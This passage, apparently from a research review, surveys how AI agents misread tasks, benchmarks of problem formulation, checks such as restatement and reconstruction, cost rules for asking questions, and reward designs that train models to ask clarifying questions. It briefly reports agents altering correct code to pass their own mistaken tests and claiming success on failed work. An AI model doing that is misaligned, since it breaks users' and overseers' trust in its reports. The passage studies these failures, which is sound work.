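The definition concerns the model's structure, not its numbers. OR-Clarify leaves the numbers visible, so it would not test whether an agent notices that the factory's planner has misquoted a price.

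Ge and colleagues grade the slots by severity. A P0 slot can change the problem itself, such as whether a courier must return to the starting point. A P1 slot can make the model materially wrong, such as whether unmet demand carries a penalty. A P2 slot is a secondary detail. The main score is the share of runs in which the agent asks about every P0 and P1 slot before saying it is ready. The judge also counts *silent assumptions*, where the agent treats an unconfirmed requirement as settled.

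| Model (multiple-choice questions) | Found every P0 and P1 slot | Silent assumptions per run | Questions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.3% | 0.46 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50.6% | 0.69 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.9% | 0.66 | 2.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 43.4% | 0.71 | 2.0 |

In these runs the agent offered three possible answers and the user could write in another. Open questions gave similar results, and Claude Opus 4.8 again came first with 58.3 per cent.

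Ge and colleagues also built InterOPT, a method that keeps a running list of gaps and ties each question to one of them. With multiple-choice questions, it raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score from 50.6 to 67.5 per cent, but the number of questions rose from about 2 to 10. With open questions, it scored 53.8 per cent, below the 58.3 per cent for an interview method adapted from another system, and 40.6 per cent of InterOPT's runs stopped too early.

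Every request in OR-Clarify has at least one hidden slot, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent can recognise a request that was complete from the start. An agent also gets credit for a slot as soon as it asks the right question, whether or not it would use the answer correctly in a model.

### Choosing the statistical problem

In statistics, the corresponding step is deciding what kind of analysis would answer a question. *Deluded data science*, published in *Significance*, calls this "an extra-statistical matter" and observes that teaching concentrates on techniques and assumes somebody has already formulated the question.

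*Benchmarking Language Models for Statistical Problem Formulation* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides problem formulation into two tasks. The system must classify the statistical problem, then find the relevant variables and assign each a role. Suppose the online shop's manager asks whether new packaging has reduced breakages. The problem is to compare two proportions. Whether a parcel broke is the outcome, the type of packaging is the explanatory variable, and the parcel's tracking number is irrelevant. A system could classify the problem correctly and still choose the number of complaints as the outcome.

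The StatFormBench benchmark has 1,013 examples from five statistics textbooks and a library of data science cases, sorted into 20 broad and 85 narrow categories. The best of 14 models chose the right narrow category 72.0 per cent of the time. The best score for the overlap between the chosen variables and the correct ones was 63.2. No model was consistently best at both tasks, and more elaborate prompts helped little or unevenly.

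These scores isolate formulation more cleanly than *OR-License*'s error categories, because the system doesn't have to calculate anything. But they don't measure how serious each mistake is. Confusing some neighbouring categories may barely change the conclusion, while choosing one wrong variable can ruin an analysis. The examples also come mostly from textbooks, whose questions tend to have a recognised answer.

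### Scope errors

Leek and Peng (2015) wrote in *What is the question?* that the most common error in data analysis is mistaking the type of question. They distinguished six types. A *descriptive* question is about summarising the data, an *exploratory* one is about finding patterns, and an *inferential* one is about whether a pattern holds beyond the sample. A *predictive* question is about unseen cases, a *causal* one is about what an intervention would change, and a *mechanistic* one is about the process behind the result. The online shop might find that customers whose parcels arrive late order less often. That pattern alone does not answer the manager's causal question of whether faster delivery would increase orders.

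Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?*, used the six types to build SDABench, which has 6,000 questions on synthetic data and 527 on real data. They sorted each wrong answer by its first error. A *scope error* means misinterpreting the target or the limits of the task. The other categories are choosing the wrong variables, using the wrong method, misjudging how variables are related, and drawing an unsupported conclusion. For each category, they divided the number of errors by the number of questions on which that error could occur.

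Scope errors were most common in geography, at 9.9 per cent, while errors of method reached 29.8 per cent in biology. The more advanced of the 15 models made fewer errors of scope and variable choice but still made errors of method and relationship.

The rate of scope errors is low partly because of how the test questions were selected. Shi and colleagues removed 779 candidate questions for faults such as ambiguous wording and underspecified variables. This made the marking reliable, but it also removed the kind of request that people are most likely to misread. Their result shows that better models rarely mistake the target of a clearly worded question, but those models could still often misread a real client's brief.

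### Four definitions of a formulation error

The four benchmarks draw the line between formulating and solving in different places.

| Benchmark | What it treats as a formulation error | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| *OR-License* | Any error that experts trace to the seven categories other than implementation | Reruns with the formulation supplied |
| OR-Clarify | Declaring readiness before asking about every important withheld requirement | Writing and solving the model |
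| StatFormBench | Choosing the wrong statistical problem, variables or roles | Carrying out the analysis |
| SDABench | A scope error, if it is the first error; wrong variables and methods have their own categories | Vague requests |

Suppose the manager asks whether a new courier has reduced the share of late parcels, but a system compares average delivery times. StatFormBench would mark the system as having chosen the wrong kind of problem. SDABench might classify the mistake as a scope error or an error of method, depending on how the reviewer read the system's reasoning. OR-Clarify would penalise the system only if the request had omitted what the manager cared about and the system had not asked about it.

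The percentages therefore can't be averaged or ranked. The definitions also explain much of the apparent contradiction between *OR-License*, where formulation errors dominate, and SDABench, where they decline as models improve. Many of the errors that *OR-License* counts under formulation, such as mishandling stock from one day to the next, would fall under method or relationships in SDABench. Under the definitions used here, an error is best classed as a formulation error if it changed which answer would count as right. Choosing average times did, but choosing an unsuitable test for the difference in late parcels did not.

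### When the client's brief is mistaken

None of the four benchmarks tests whether the client's brief was misconceived. StatFormBench and SDABench mark answers against a fixed key. In OR-Clarify, the user's hidden requirements are correct by definition, and in OR-License, the hidden checks enforce the client's original rules. Under this kind of scoring, an agent hired to schedule the slow elevators more efficiently would get full marks for an excellent schedule and zero for proposing mirrors instead.

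The clients' acceptance of the experts' work shows only that it satisfied the people who had paid for it. A client who starts with the wrong problem may accept a good solution to it, as Kimball's engineer nearly did.

To check whether an agent notices a mistaken brief, a tester could use finished projects in which the client later changed the question. The agent would receive the original brief and only the data available at the time, and the tester would record whether it raised the issue that changed the client's mind. Projects in which the brief proved sound would serve as controls. People besides the original client would have to help write the reference formulation, perhaps through a problem structuring method. The agent should still deliver the requested work unless the client agrees to change it.

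## Checking the problem while the work is under way

All of these tests need a tester who already knows the right answer. In everyday use nobody does, so people have to judge from the request, the work so far and the system's own account of that work.

### Why a system's own checks miss a misreading

Suppose the online shop's agent misreads the manager's question about delivery times as a request for the average. It writes a program that returns three days, then a test that adds up the times, divides by the number of parcels and also gets three days. The test passes because the agent based both the program and the test on the same misreading.

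*Terminal-Bench 3.0* (Park, 2026) describes this pattern in 2,980 failed attempts at 45 hard command-line tasks. Agents ran a check in 76.8 per cent of the failed attempts and 76.4 per cent of the successful ones. One agent ran its program 100 times and got identical output each time, but every run used the same assignment of work, which the task's hidden check varied. Park attributes 38.4 per cent of the failures to misreading the problem. That share depends heavily on the choice of tasks, because the failure labels are based on the trap that reviewers had identified in each task. The post also comes from Turing, a company that builds training and evaluation data for AI developers.

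Research papers report similar results. *FeatureArc* (2026) gave ten agents software features to build in stages and scored each stage with hidden tests. The agents' own tests passed at the end of 73.8 per cent of stages. Of those stages, 52.7 per cent passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4 per cent of all stages. Passing the agent's own tests therefore multiplied the odds that a stage was correct by about 1.1. A check that passed 90 per cent of correct stages and 20 per cent of incorrect ones would multiply those odds by 4.5.

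Writing more tests helped little. When the agents' tests covered every stated requirement, 54.9 per cent of stages passed. In 239 stages, the hidden tests failed even though the agent's own tests covered every requirement and passed, and no earlier failure had caused the problem. Just over half of these failures came from wrong logic or a misread specification. In 34 of a sample of 60, the specifications stated the behaviour that the agent got wrong. In the other 26, the agent could have worked it out from the specifications or the existing code.

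Self-checks are still worth running. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy rose by an average of 25.4 percentage points between ten agents' first complete solutions and their final ones. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 92.7 per cent of the time, but when it reported none, the solution was right only 51.5 per cent of the time. Luo and colleagues don't separate misreadings of the task from slips, so we can't tell how many of the missed errors were misreadings.

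An agent may change correct work to fit a mistaken test. In *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026), an agent building mail software reversed the order of a command's arguments to match a test it had written, although the official standard in its folder gave the right order. Agents that passed steps where others failed differed mainly in what they checked their work against, such as an official test suite or the behaviour of the original program. *VeriSimpl* (2026) applies the same idea to optimization models. It uses the solver to build simplified diagnostic questions, so the language model doesn't have to write its own tests.

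Tests that somebody else wrote are not always enough, though. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) examined 300 failed coding attempts, 184 of which ended with a passing test run and a claim of success. In 93 of those, the agent had run the project's own test suite. A project's existing tests seldom cover a newly requested feature.

### Restating the problem to the user

The easiest way to get outside evidence is for the system to write down the problem as it understands it and ask the user to confirm it. A useful restatement includes the choices that would change under a different interpretation of the request. The shop's manager would approve "I will analyse delivery times" however the system had interpreted the request, but would probably object to "I will report the average, which many parcels exceed".

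A restatement written from the request alone can repeat the user's words and hide the misreading. Mirchev, Costea and Singh (2024) instead base the restatement on the work itself. They adjust a program, its formal specification and a test until all three agree, then translate the resulting description into ordinary language so the developer can check whether what the program would do matches the request.

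Research on translation suggests that users' approval is weak evidence that a system is solving the right problem. Someone who can't read a translation can have it translated back and compare the result with the original. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a paper on errors in farm machinery manuals, describes a study in which back-translation raised 52 users' confidence but not the quality of their translations. In another study, physicians using back-translation caught a critical error in a medication instruction more often than those using an automatic quality estimate. The two results are hard to compare because the readers and the stakes differed. Still, a system would do well to ask about the details that matter most ("Is this a promise to customers?") rather than whether the whole text looks right.

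### Reconstructing the problem from the finished work

A reviewer who has just read the request "sort this list" expects the work to sort the list, and may think it does when it doesn't. The remedy is to give a second reader only the finished work, ask them to write down which problem it solves, and compare their answer with the request.

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) automates the check that a formal specification matches its requirement. One model translates the specification into plain English without access to the requirement, and another compares that translation with the requirement without access to the specification. In one example, the requirement was to remove the front element of an array. The first model translated the specification as keeping every element except the last, and the second model flagged the conflict.

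The test of claimcheck used 3,234 pairs of requirements and specifications in four formal languages. About a third of the specifications were harmless rewrites, so a model couldn't score well just by noticing edits. The score averages the share of faithful specifications that a method accepts and the share of unfaithful ones that it rejects. Across the languages, claimcheck scored between 88 and 93 per cent, while a single model that had the same guidance and saw both the requirement and the specification scored between 83 and 89. When claimcheck's translating model could see the requirement, the share of unfaithful specifications caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points.

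The two-step method's advantage may not last as models improve. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 91 to 95 per cent when it compared both texts directly. With the same guidance, it did about as well alone as with the two-step method, although that comparison used a weaker version of claimcheck in which the judge also saw the specification. Amster and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which translating back did worse than direct comparison. Their own specifications were short, while an agent's work may run to thousands of lines.

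People can also check whether a task matches the original intent. For *TerminalWorld* (2026), three researchers read recordings of command-line sessions and wrote one sentence on what each person had been trying to do, before looking at the task that a program had generated from the recording. A majority of the researchers judged 136 of 150 generated tasks faithful to the original intent, and each pair of researchers agreed on 93 to 95 per cent of the tasks.

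A helpful reader who reconstructs the problem may correct an error that the reconstruction should expose. *INVAR-Agri* mentions a mistranslation of "tit for tat" that became perfect English when it was translated back. File names, comments and summaries can also reveal the request, so whoever sets up the check should remove them. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) adds another translation, from the plain English back into formal language. If the two formal versions differ, a language model identifies which translation lost the meaning.

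### Sampling several readings

A system can also write out its reading of the request several times, before doing any work, and measure how far the readings disagree. If a share *p*ᵢ of them adopts reading *i*, the chance that two readings drawn at random differ is

D = 1 − Σ *p*ᵢ².

If six out of ten readings are about the average delivery time and four are about the time within which 95 per cent of parcels arrive, D is 1 − (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.48, and the system should ask the user which is meant. It should compare readings rather than answers, because two different problems can have the same answer in a given month. Sampling at every step of a long task multiplies the computation required, but sampling the request once at the start takes fairly little.

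Agreement is reassuring only if the readers would make different mistakes. Suppose each reader misreads a fifth of requests. If their mistakes are independent, three readers will all misread the same request 0.8 per cent of the time. If half of their mistakes come from wording that misleads everybody, the figure is just over 10 per cent, and adding readers cannot bring it below 10. Most models got the car-wash question wrong in every repeat, so repeating it would have revealed no disagreement. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that declared a job done because three clues agreed, even though all three came from the same failed attempt.

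Accounts of a problem from different people are more useful than repeated readings of one account. In *The First Step of Decision Making*, She, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 one, two or three flawed descriptions of the same problem, and its solutions were more accurate when it had more descriptions. One description could supply what another had left out or correct what it had got wrong.

### Separating doubt about the request from doubt about the next step

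An agent shopping for a shirt may be unsure because many shirts look alike or because the user never mentioned a colour. A single confidence score doesn't distinguish these two causes, although only the missing colour calls for a question. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) has the agent report two numbers at each step: its confidence in the next action, and how much the request leaves open, from 0 (only one correct interpretation) to 1 (critical details missing). The agent must ask for clarification if the second number is 0.5 or above.

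Matsnev tested this with five models on household and shopping tasks, about half of which were missing a detail. The scores below are averages of F1, which combines the share of a model's questions that were warranted with the share of incomplete tasks on which it asked one. The last row is a calculation for comparison.

| Method | Household tasks | Shopping tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One confidence score, forgotten after each step | 0.39 | 0.18 |
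| One confidence score, kept in the agent's history | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Separate scores for request and action | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Asking every time | about 0.67 | about 0.67 |

Separating the scores clearly beat the single-score methods, but by this measure it barely matched asking every time on household tasks and did worse on shopping tasks. The share of correct decisions about whether to ask is more informative, because asking every time would get only half of them right. Separating the scores got 68 per cent right on household tasks and 49 per cent on shopping tasks, the latter no better than chance.

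Across all the benchmarks, agents with separate scores also completed slightly fewer tasks than agents using the simplest method (27.0 per cent against 28.6 per cent). Matsnev attributes this to the agents spending effort on debating the request that they needed to spend on the task. A more basic limit is that agents will report a request uncertainty of 0 when they misread a request without noticing any ambiguity.

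### Which errors each check can catch

| Error | Restatement to the user | Reconstruction from the work | Disagreement between readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system misreads a clear request | Yes, if the user reads closely | Yes | Only if some samples read it correctly |
| The request has two reasonable readings | Yes | Only if the user sees the reconstruction | Usually |
| The system states the right goal but pursues another | No | Yes | No |
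| The planner forgets to mention overtime | Only if it jogs the planner's memory | Only if it jogs the planner's memory | Rarely |
| The user and the system share a false belief | No | Only if the reader knows better | No |

Restatement can reveal a misreading before the work begins, and reconstruction can reveal a substituted goal afterwards, so the two complement each other well. To catch a false belief that everyone shares, somebody has to check a source that nobody in the conversation wrote, such as the outside firm's price list.

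### AMAO: repair, then accept, ask or escalate

She and colleagues combine several of these ideas in AMAO, a procedure for operations research problems that tries to correct the problem description before any system writes a mathematical model. Their opening example, in which a planner overlooks overtime, is close to the factory case.

Checking the problem during the work depends on distinguishing errors that can be corrected from the description alone from errors that need new information. Let S(*d*) be the set of problems that a description *d* could reasonably mean. An error or gap is *recoverable* if S(*d*) is not empty and every problem in it implies the same correction. A description is *source-sufficient* if all its errors and gaps are recoverable. Suppose the planner writes that the outside firm charges "about 11, I think", and adds that 100 units from it cost 2,000 at this month's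 price. The error is recoverable because the added figures give a price of 20 per unit. Without them it isn't, even if a system happens to guess 20.

The procedure runs as follows:

1. **Repair.** A language model with specialised components for decisions, data, objectives and constraints rewrites the description. It looks for inconsistencies and for phrases such as "I think".
2. **Judge sufficiency.** Another model reads the original description without the rewrite, so a plausible guess can't hide a gap. It either accepts the description or lists what is missing, without suggesting values.
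3. **Accept or ask.** If the description is sufficient, the rewrite goes forward. Otherwise a third model questions the user for up to five turns, recording the evidence for each fact and leaving correct details alone.
4. **Escalate.** If an essential fact is still missing or disputed, the case goes to a person.

The researchers took problems from three public collections and had language models insert errors and hesitant phrases. The 414 test descriptions contained 1,128 errors, and only 91 of the descriptions were source-sufficient. The table gives the share of correct solutions after the repair step, before anyone asked a question. A solution counted as correct if its value was within about 1 per cent of the reference.

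| System | 91 sufficient descriptions | 323 insufficient descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, ordinary step-by-step prompt | 48.4% | 31.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash with AMAO | 75.5% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-32B with AMAO, after tuning | 85.3% | 53.4% |

Training the repair model on pairs of flawed and corrected descriptions raised Qwen3-32B's overall accuracy from 32.5 to 60.4 per cent. The best models without this training reached 45.1 per cent. The repair step barely changed accuracy on the original error-free problems, so it did not seem to damage good descriptions.

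Some of the gain from tuning probably would not carry over to real planners. The tuned model correctly repaired 80.4 per cent of the errors labelled unrecoverable, even though by definition it could not have deduced those repairs from the description. It may have learned patterns in how the program inserted errors, or the base model may have seen the public problems before. The researchers acknowledge that a matching repair doesn't show that the description supported it.

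The sufficiency judge was right about 82.9 per cent of the descriptions, whereas asking about every one would have been right for 78.0 per cent. It caught 286 of the 323 insufficient descriptions. But 37 of the 94 it accepted, about two in five, lacked necessary information.

The questioning step did better. A simulated user gave complete, partial, uncertain, wrong or conflicting answers, or none. The system fully repaired 1,465 (90.7 per cent) of the 1,615 tasks that the answers made repairable, and it needed fewer than two replies per task on average. This test used the correct labels, rather than the sufficiency judge, to select the descriptions that needed questions. In a smaller experiment without the instructions to preserve correct details, the system still repaired 99.4 per cent of the missing facts, but only 84 per cent of the descriptions were right as a whole. This suggests that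 a system can fix one part of a problem while damaging another.

She and colleagues combined the recorded results of all the steps, with a smaller tuned model doing the repairs, and estimated that asking questions raised accuracy from 47.1 to 73.2 per cent. With perfect decisions about when to ask, it would have been 76.8 per cent. Both estimates assume that needless questions do no harm, so asking about every description would also give 76.8 per cent. Compared with asking every time, using the judge avoided 94 conversations but lost 15 correct solutions, which is worthwhile only if a wrong solution is less of a burden than about six conversations.

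### When a question is worth asking

The same comparison gives a general rule. Let *p* be the chance that the system's reading is wrong, *L* the loss if it is, *q* the cost of a question, and *r* the share of wrong readings that the question would put right. Going ahead costs *pL* on average. Asking costs *q* + (1 − *r*)*pL*. The system should therefore ask when

*rpL* > *q*.

Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the system has misread the task, and that a misreading would waste 60 minutes. The expected loss is then 18 minutes. Asking a 5-minute question that catches 90 per cent of misreadings reduces the expected loss to 5 + 0.1 × 18 = 6.8 minutes, a saving of 11.2 minutes. Asking saves time on average whenever the chance of a misreading exceeds 5 / (0.9 × 60), or about 9 per cent. If a misreading would waste only 6 minutes, the chance would have to exceed about 93 per cent.

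This is why a fixed threshold such as Matsnev's 0.5 can't suit every task. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has an agent weigh the expected gain from a question against the burden on the user. In four settings, from guessing games to medical diagnosis, this method consistently matched or beat the best hand-tuned thresholds.

The benefit of a question also shrinks as work proceeds. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, withheld a detail from the request and supplied it at a chosen point in the run. When the missing detail was the goal, these were the chances that at least one of three attempts succeeded on short tasks using software tools:

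| When the agent learned the goal | Success |
|---|---|
| From the start | 80% |
| After 10% of the work | 78% |
| After 30% | 50% |
| After 50% | 44% |
| Never | 40% |

An answer after 10 per cent of the work recovered 95 per cent of the lost success, but an answer after 30 per cent recovered only a quarter. If *r* falls to 0.25 in the example above, asking loses 5 + 0.75 × 18 = 18.5 minutes, slightly more than going ahead. The tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so the 10 per cent point came at the first or second action. Each category had at most 28 combinations of task and model, and an agent free to start again could recover more. Gulati and colleagues conclude that answers about which data to use stay valuable until about halfway, but answers given at that point recovered only about an eighth of the lost success.

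The observed models mostly asked questions too late or not at all. In 100 sessions each, GPT-5.2 asked in 52, on average 43 per cent of the way through; Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23, about halfway through; and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. A late question can still be worthwhile when something specific looks wrong, as some late questions in *OR-License* were.

The hardest quantity to estimate is *p*. Matsnev found that agents' confidence in their actions exceeded their success rate on every benchmark, and their estimates of *p* may be just as optimistic. A system that estimates *p* at 5 per cent when it is actually 30 per cent will skip the question in the example and lose 11.2 minutes on average. It is safer to set *p* to the misreading rate testers measured on similar requests.

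### Irreversible actions

If the user can easily correct the result, going ahead may be a better way to find out what they want than asking a question. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) tested an assistant whose users could correct it afterwards, and the assistant inferred that a question often added nothing. If nobody can undo the action, the system can't rely on later correction, and the loss from a wrong reading is usually larger. The table uses the same 30 per cent chance of a wrong reading and the same 5-minute question, which settles 90 per cent of cases.

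| Action | Loss if the reading is wrong | Expected cost of going ahead | Expected cost of asking | Ask if the chance of a wrong reading exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a plan that the user will read | 10 minutes | 3 minutes | 5.3 minutes | 56% |
| Carry out a long analysis | 60 minutes | 18 minutes | 6.8 minutes | 9% |
| Place an order that nobody can cancel | 600 minutes | 180 minutes | 23 minutes | 0.9% |

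The factory's agent should therefore draft the plan straight away, state its assumptions, and wait for approval before placing the order. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) points out that an agent can work on other things while it waits for an answer.

One question may not be enough before an irreversible step. After the planner answers, a 3 per cent chance of a wrong order remains, which accounts for 18 of the 23 expected minutes. Another 5-minute check that resolved 90 per cent of the remaining cases would reduce the total to 11.8 minutes. Asking the planner the same question again would resolve almost none of them and raise the total to about 28 minutes. The extra check should therefore use other evidence, such as the price list or a colleague who reads only the order and describes what it is for.

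## Training systems to settle the problem before solving it

Someone has to arrange restatements, second readers and price-list checks each time a system takes on a task. Training could teach the system to routinely find out what the task is on its own, but ordinary training tends to discourage this.

### Why ordinary training discourages questions

Many developers train chatbots on the preferences of annotators, who read a conversation and rank possible replies. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) suggests that this training is why models so often assume one reading of an ambiguous request. An annotator who sees only the next reply will tend to rank a complete answer above a clarifying question, because the question hasn't yet produced a useful answer.

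Suppose ten managers ask a system how long deliveries take. Six want the average, which is three days, and four want the time within which 95 per cent of parcels arrive. If the system is graded on its first reply alone, answering "three days" satisfies six managers, while asking which figure they want satisfies none. If it is graded after the managers have answered and it has replied again, asking can satisfy all ten.

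Zhang and colleagues therefore simulated each user's response and the model's next reply, and judged the model's first reply by whether the user ended up with the right answer. When asking a question and answering directly did equally well, they preferred the direct answer, so the model wasn't rewarded for needless questions. Training on these judgments instead of ordinary preference labels raised a combined measure of correct and complete answers by 4 to 5 points in three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. This result makes their explanation more plausible, but it can't show what happened in commercial training.

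Tests of finished work create a similar incentive. Trinh and colleagues point out that common coding benchmarks give complete instructions and score only the result, so an agent that correctly guesses a missing requirement gets the same score as one that asks.

Training a model on examples of good clarifying questions may not be enough to make it ask them. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained Qwen2.5 models to imitate about 1,300 conversations containing clarifying questions. The models never asked anything when tested on questions about financial tables.

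The methods below instead use reinforcement learning. Most compare several conversations that start from the same request, so the system learns to ask more questions only if the conversations containing them score better.

### Crediting a question for what the reply reveals

One approach rewards a model according to how much an exchange with the user reveals about what they want. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to ask questions on behalf of a separate customer service agent. The reward is the increase in the log probability that the small model assigns to the customer's true goal, averaged over the words of the goal. The reward is zero if the model asks nothing and can be negative if it asks a distracting question, so the model has a reason to ask only when it helps. Training reduced its questions from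 4.2 to 1.3 per task.

Li and colleagues published a related method, CIGAsk, in September 2026. It credits each question with

gain = log P(*y* | conversation with the reply) − log P(*y* | conversation without the reply),

where *y* is the right answer and P comes from a frozen model, a copy that stays the same throughout training. CIGAsk limits the gain to between −0.5 and 2 and multiplies it by 0.3. The final answer earns up to 1 point. If the dataset labels the request ambiguous, the system gains 0.3 for asking at least one question and loses 0.3 for asking none. If the label says the request is clear, asking costs 0.3 and not asking earns nothing.

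Suppose the manager wants the six-day figure, and the frozen model gives "6" a probability of 0.2 before the manager's reply and 0.8 after it. The gain is log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, which is worth 0.42 points.

| What the system does | Answer | Credit for the reply | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks which figure the manager wants, then answers 6 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 1.72 |
| Answers 6 at once, by a lucky guess | 1 | 0 | −0.30 | 0.70 |
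| Asks for "more details", learns nothing, then answers 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Answers 3 at once | 0 | 0 | −0.30 | −0.30 |

The lucky guess now earns less than the question. (The actual training rescales the credit for replies and the other rewards separately before combining them, so the totals are only illustrative.)

Both parts of the reward seem necessary. On the financial questions, the full method asked for clarification on 87 per cent of ambiguous requests. Without the bonus, it asked on only 17 per cent. Without the credit for replies, it asked on 76 per cent, but its answers after asking were less accurate. When the model in training did the scoring instead of the frozen one, the share fell to 23 per cent. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

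### Crediting questions that matter and that users can answer

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) first tested which missing information most reduces a coding agent's success rate. They removed different kinds of information from bug reports and gave the agent 700 of the shortened reports. Its success rate fell from 43.8 to 23.7 per cent. Missing error messages seemed to matter most, followed by missing details of how to make the change, although the estimates overlapped.

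Their method, CLARITI, trains a model to write a set of questions before a separate agent starts work. Four scores count equally towards the reward:

1. the share of questions whose answers are not already in the report;
2. the share that are not generic or repetitive;
3. the share that the user could answer, judged by whether the answer appears in the original report;
4. the importance of the information requested, based on the 700 trials.

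A set of questions that fails an early check earns no reward for the later ones. Without the first check, a model could earn credit for asking about something the user has already said, because such questions are easy to answer. For example, a model told that a build failed with exit code 1 could ask for the exit code. Answerability also mattered. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues left it out of the reward, the agent solved 24.4 per cent of the tasks, barely more than the 22.4 per cent it solved without asking questions.

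The reward doesn't include whether the agent fixed the bug, because running the agent for every set of questions would take too much computation. The importance weights are used as a proxy for that result. An error message has a weight of 0.340, and the software's expected behaviour has only 0.105. That may be sensible for bugs, where the expected behaviour is often obvious, but it would suit a system planning school lunches poorly, because there the main thing to find out is what people want.

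Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, use a checklist for each request. Their benchmark, AskBench, turns existing exam questions into conversations. For example, a question about a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and sudden chest pain becomes one about "a patient" with chest pain, and the missing details become checkpoints. Another version keeps all the facts but adds confident false claims, and the checkpoints are the claims to correct. A larger model plays the user and grades the conversation.

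| Turn | What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before the last | Gives a final answer | −2.0 |
| Before the last | Asks about none of the checkpoints | −0.8 |
| Before the last | Asks about some of them | 0.8 |
| Before the last | Asks about all of them | 1.0 |
| Last | Answers correctly | 1.0 |
| Last | Answers wrongly | −1.0 |
| Last | Is still asking | −2.0 |

### Crediting a question for its effect on the outcome

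A reply can reveal a lot about the user without improving the work. Suppose the factory's agent doesn't know which of eight equally likely colours the planner wants for the boxes, or whether overtime is available, which is a 50% chance. Learning the colour resolves three bits of uncertainty and learning about overtime resolves only one, but only the answer about overtime changes the production plan.

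*CLEAT* (October 2026) therefore defines the value of a question as

value = average result after asking − average result after proceeding.

Both averages come from the same point in the conversation, with the same user goal. An agent that proceeds may still ask its own questions. If two runs that ask about overtime both score 1, and two runs that proceed score 1 and 0, the question's value is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A small additional model learns to predict these values. In use, it asks the question with the highest predicted value, but only if that value is above zero.

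The value of a question changes during training. For example, an agent that learns to look up overtime in the factory's records gains less from asking about it. So *CLEAT* keeps updating the predictor along with the agent. Freezing the predictor lowered average scores by 1.3 to 6.7 points in the six settings tested. Choosing which questions to try in training by information gain instead of value led to worse results than no guidance in two of the six settings.

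### Results and transfer to new tasks

The table gives one main comparison for each method. The percentages measure different things and can't be ranked against each other.

| Method | Base model | Comparison | Trained system | New material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | 23.6% of service tasks completed with no questions | 27.3%, averaged over five agents | Trained on retail; success on airline tasks rose by 5.4 points |
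| Li and colleagues (CIGAsk) | Qwen2.5-7B | Word-overlap score of 0.48 for the same model, prompted to ask when needed | 0.80 | Retrained separately for each further dataset |
| Vijayvargiya and colleagues (CLARITI) | Qwen3-8B | GPT-5: 35.6% of software tasks solved, 5.1 questions each | 36.8%, 3.0 questions each | Tested on different software projects |
| Zhao and colleagues (AskBench) | Qwen2.5-7B | 33.2% of incomplete questions answered correctly before training | 61.5% | Accuracy on a separate mathematics test rose from 32.0% to 53.9% |
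| *CLEAT* | Qwen3-4B | 77.5% correct decisions about whether to ask, for the best rival method | 84.0% | Score on an unseen guessing game rose from 49.1% to 57.7% |

CLARITI solved only three more of the 250 tasks than GPT-5, so their success rates are roughly equal, but it asked substantially fewer questions. With the complete reports, the agent solved 41.6 per cent of tasks, so CLARITI's questions recovered three quarters of the success lost to missing information. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and nobody has published the same comparison with a current one. The gain on airline tasks is also small in absolute terms, at fewer than three of the 50 tasks per agent.

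The AskBench gain is harder to interpret because training also made the model better at answering complete questions. Its accuracy on an ordinary medical exam rose from 65 to 94 per cent, and learning to ask cannot explain that rise because those questions were already complete. The earlier split of failures gives a rough correction. Averaged over the four source exams, success on complete questions (C) rose from 55.7 to 74.3 per cent, while success on incomplete ones (U) rose from 33.2 to 61.5. The loss due to missing information, C − U, therefore fell from 22.5 to 12.8 points, a real improvement but much smaller than the 28-point rise in the table. CLARITI avoids this problem because the agent that fixes the code stays the same.

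### Asking too much

All the requests that Zhao and colleagues trained on had something missing or wrong, so the training included no examples of answering a sound request straight away. On IN3, a collection of vague and complete instructions, the original model answered every complete instruction directly. The version trained on requests with missing information did so for 62.5 per cent of them, and the version trained on requests with false claims for 50 per cent. The rates reported for complete instructions are all multiples of one eighth, so the sample may have included as few as eight complete instructions.

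*CLEAT* did better on IN3. It asked for clarification on 85.6 per cent of the vague instructions and made the right decision about whether to ask on 84.0 per cent of all instructions. Since the overall figure is lower, it must have asked needless questions about more than 16 per cent of the complete instructions.

When most requests are clear, even a moderate rate of needless questions can mean that a system asks more needless questions than useful ones. On the financial questions, CIGAsk's 7-billion-parameter model asked for clarification on 87 per cent of ambiguous requests and 26 per cent of clear ones. Only 16 per cent of requests in that dataset are ambiguous, so in every 100 requests the model would question about 14 ambiguous ones and 22 clear ones, and about 61 per cent of its questions would be unnecessary. Training Gemma-2-9B with the same method reduced the rate on clear requests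 to 3 per cent, so the reward does not inherently lead to this many needless questions.

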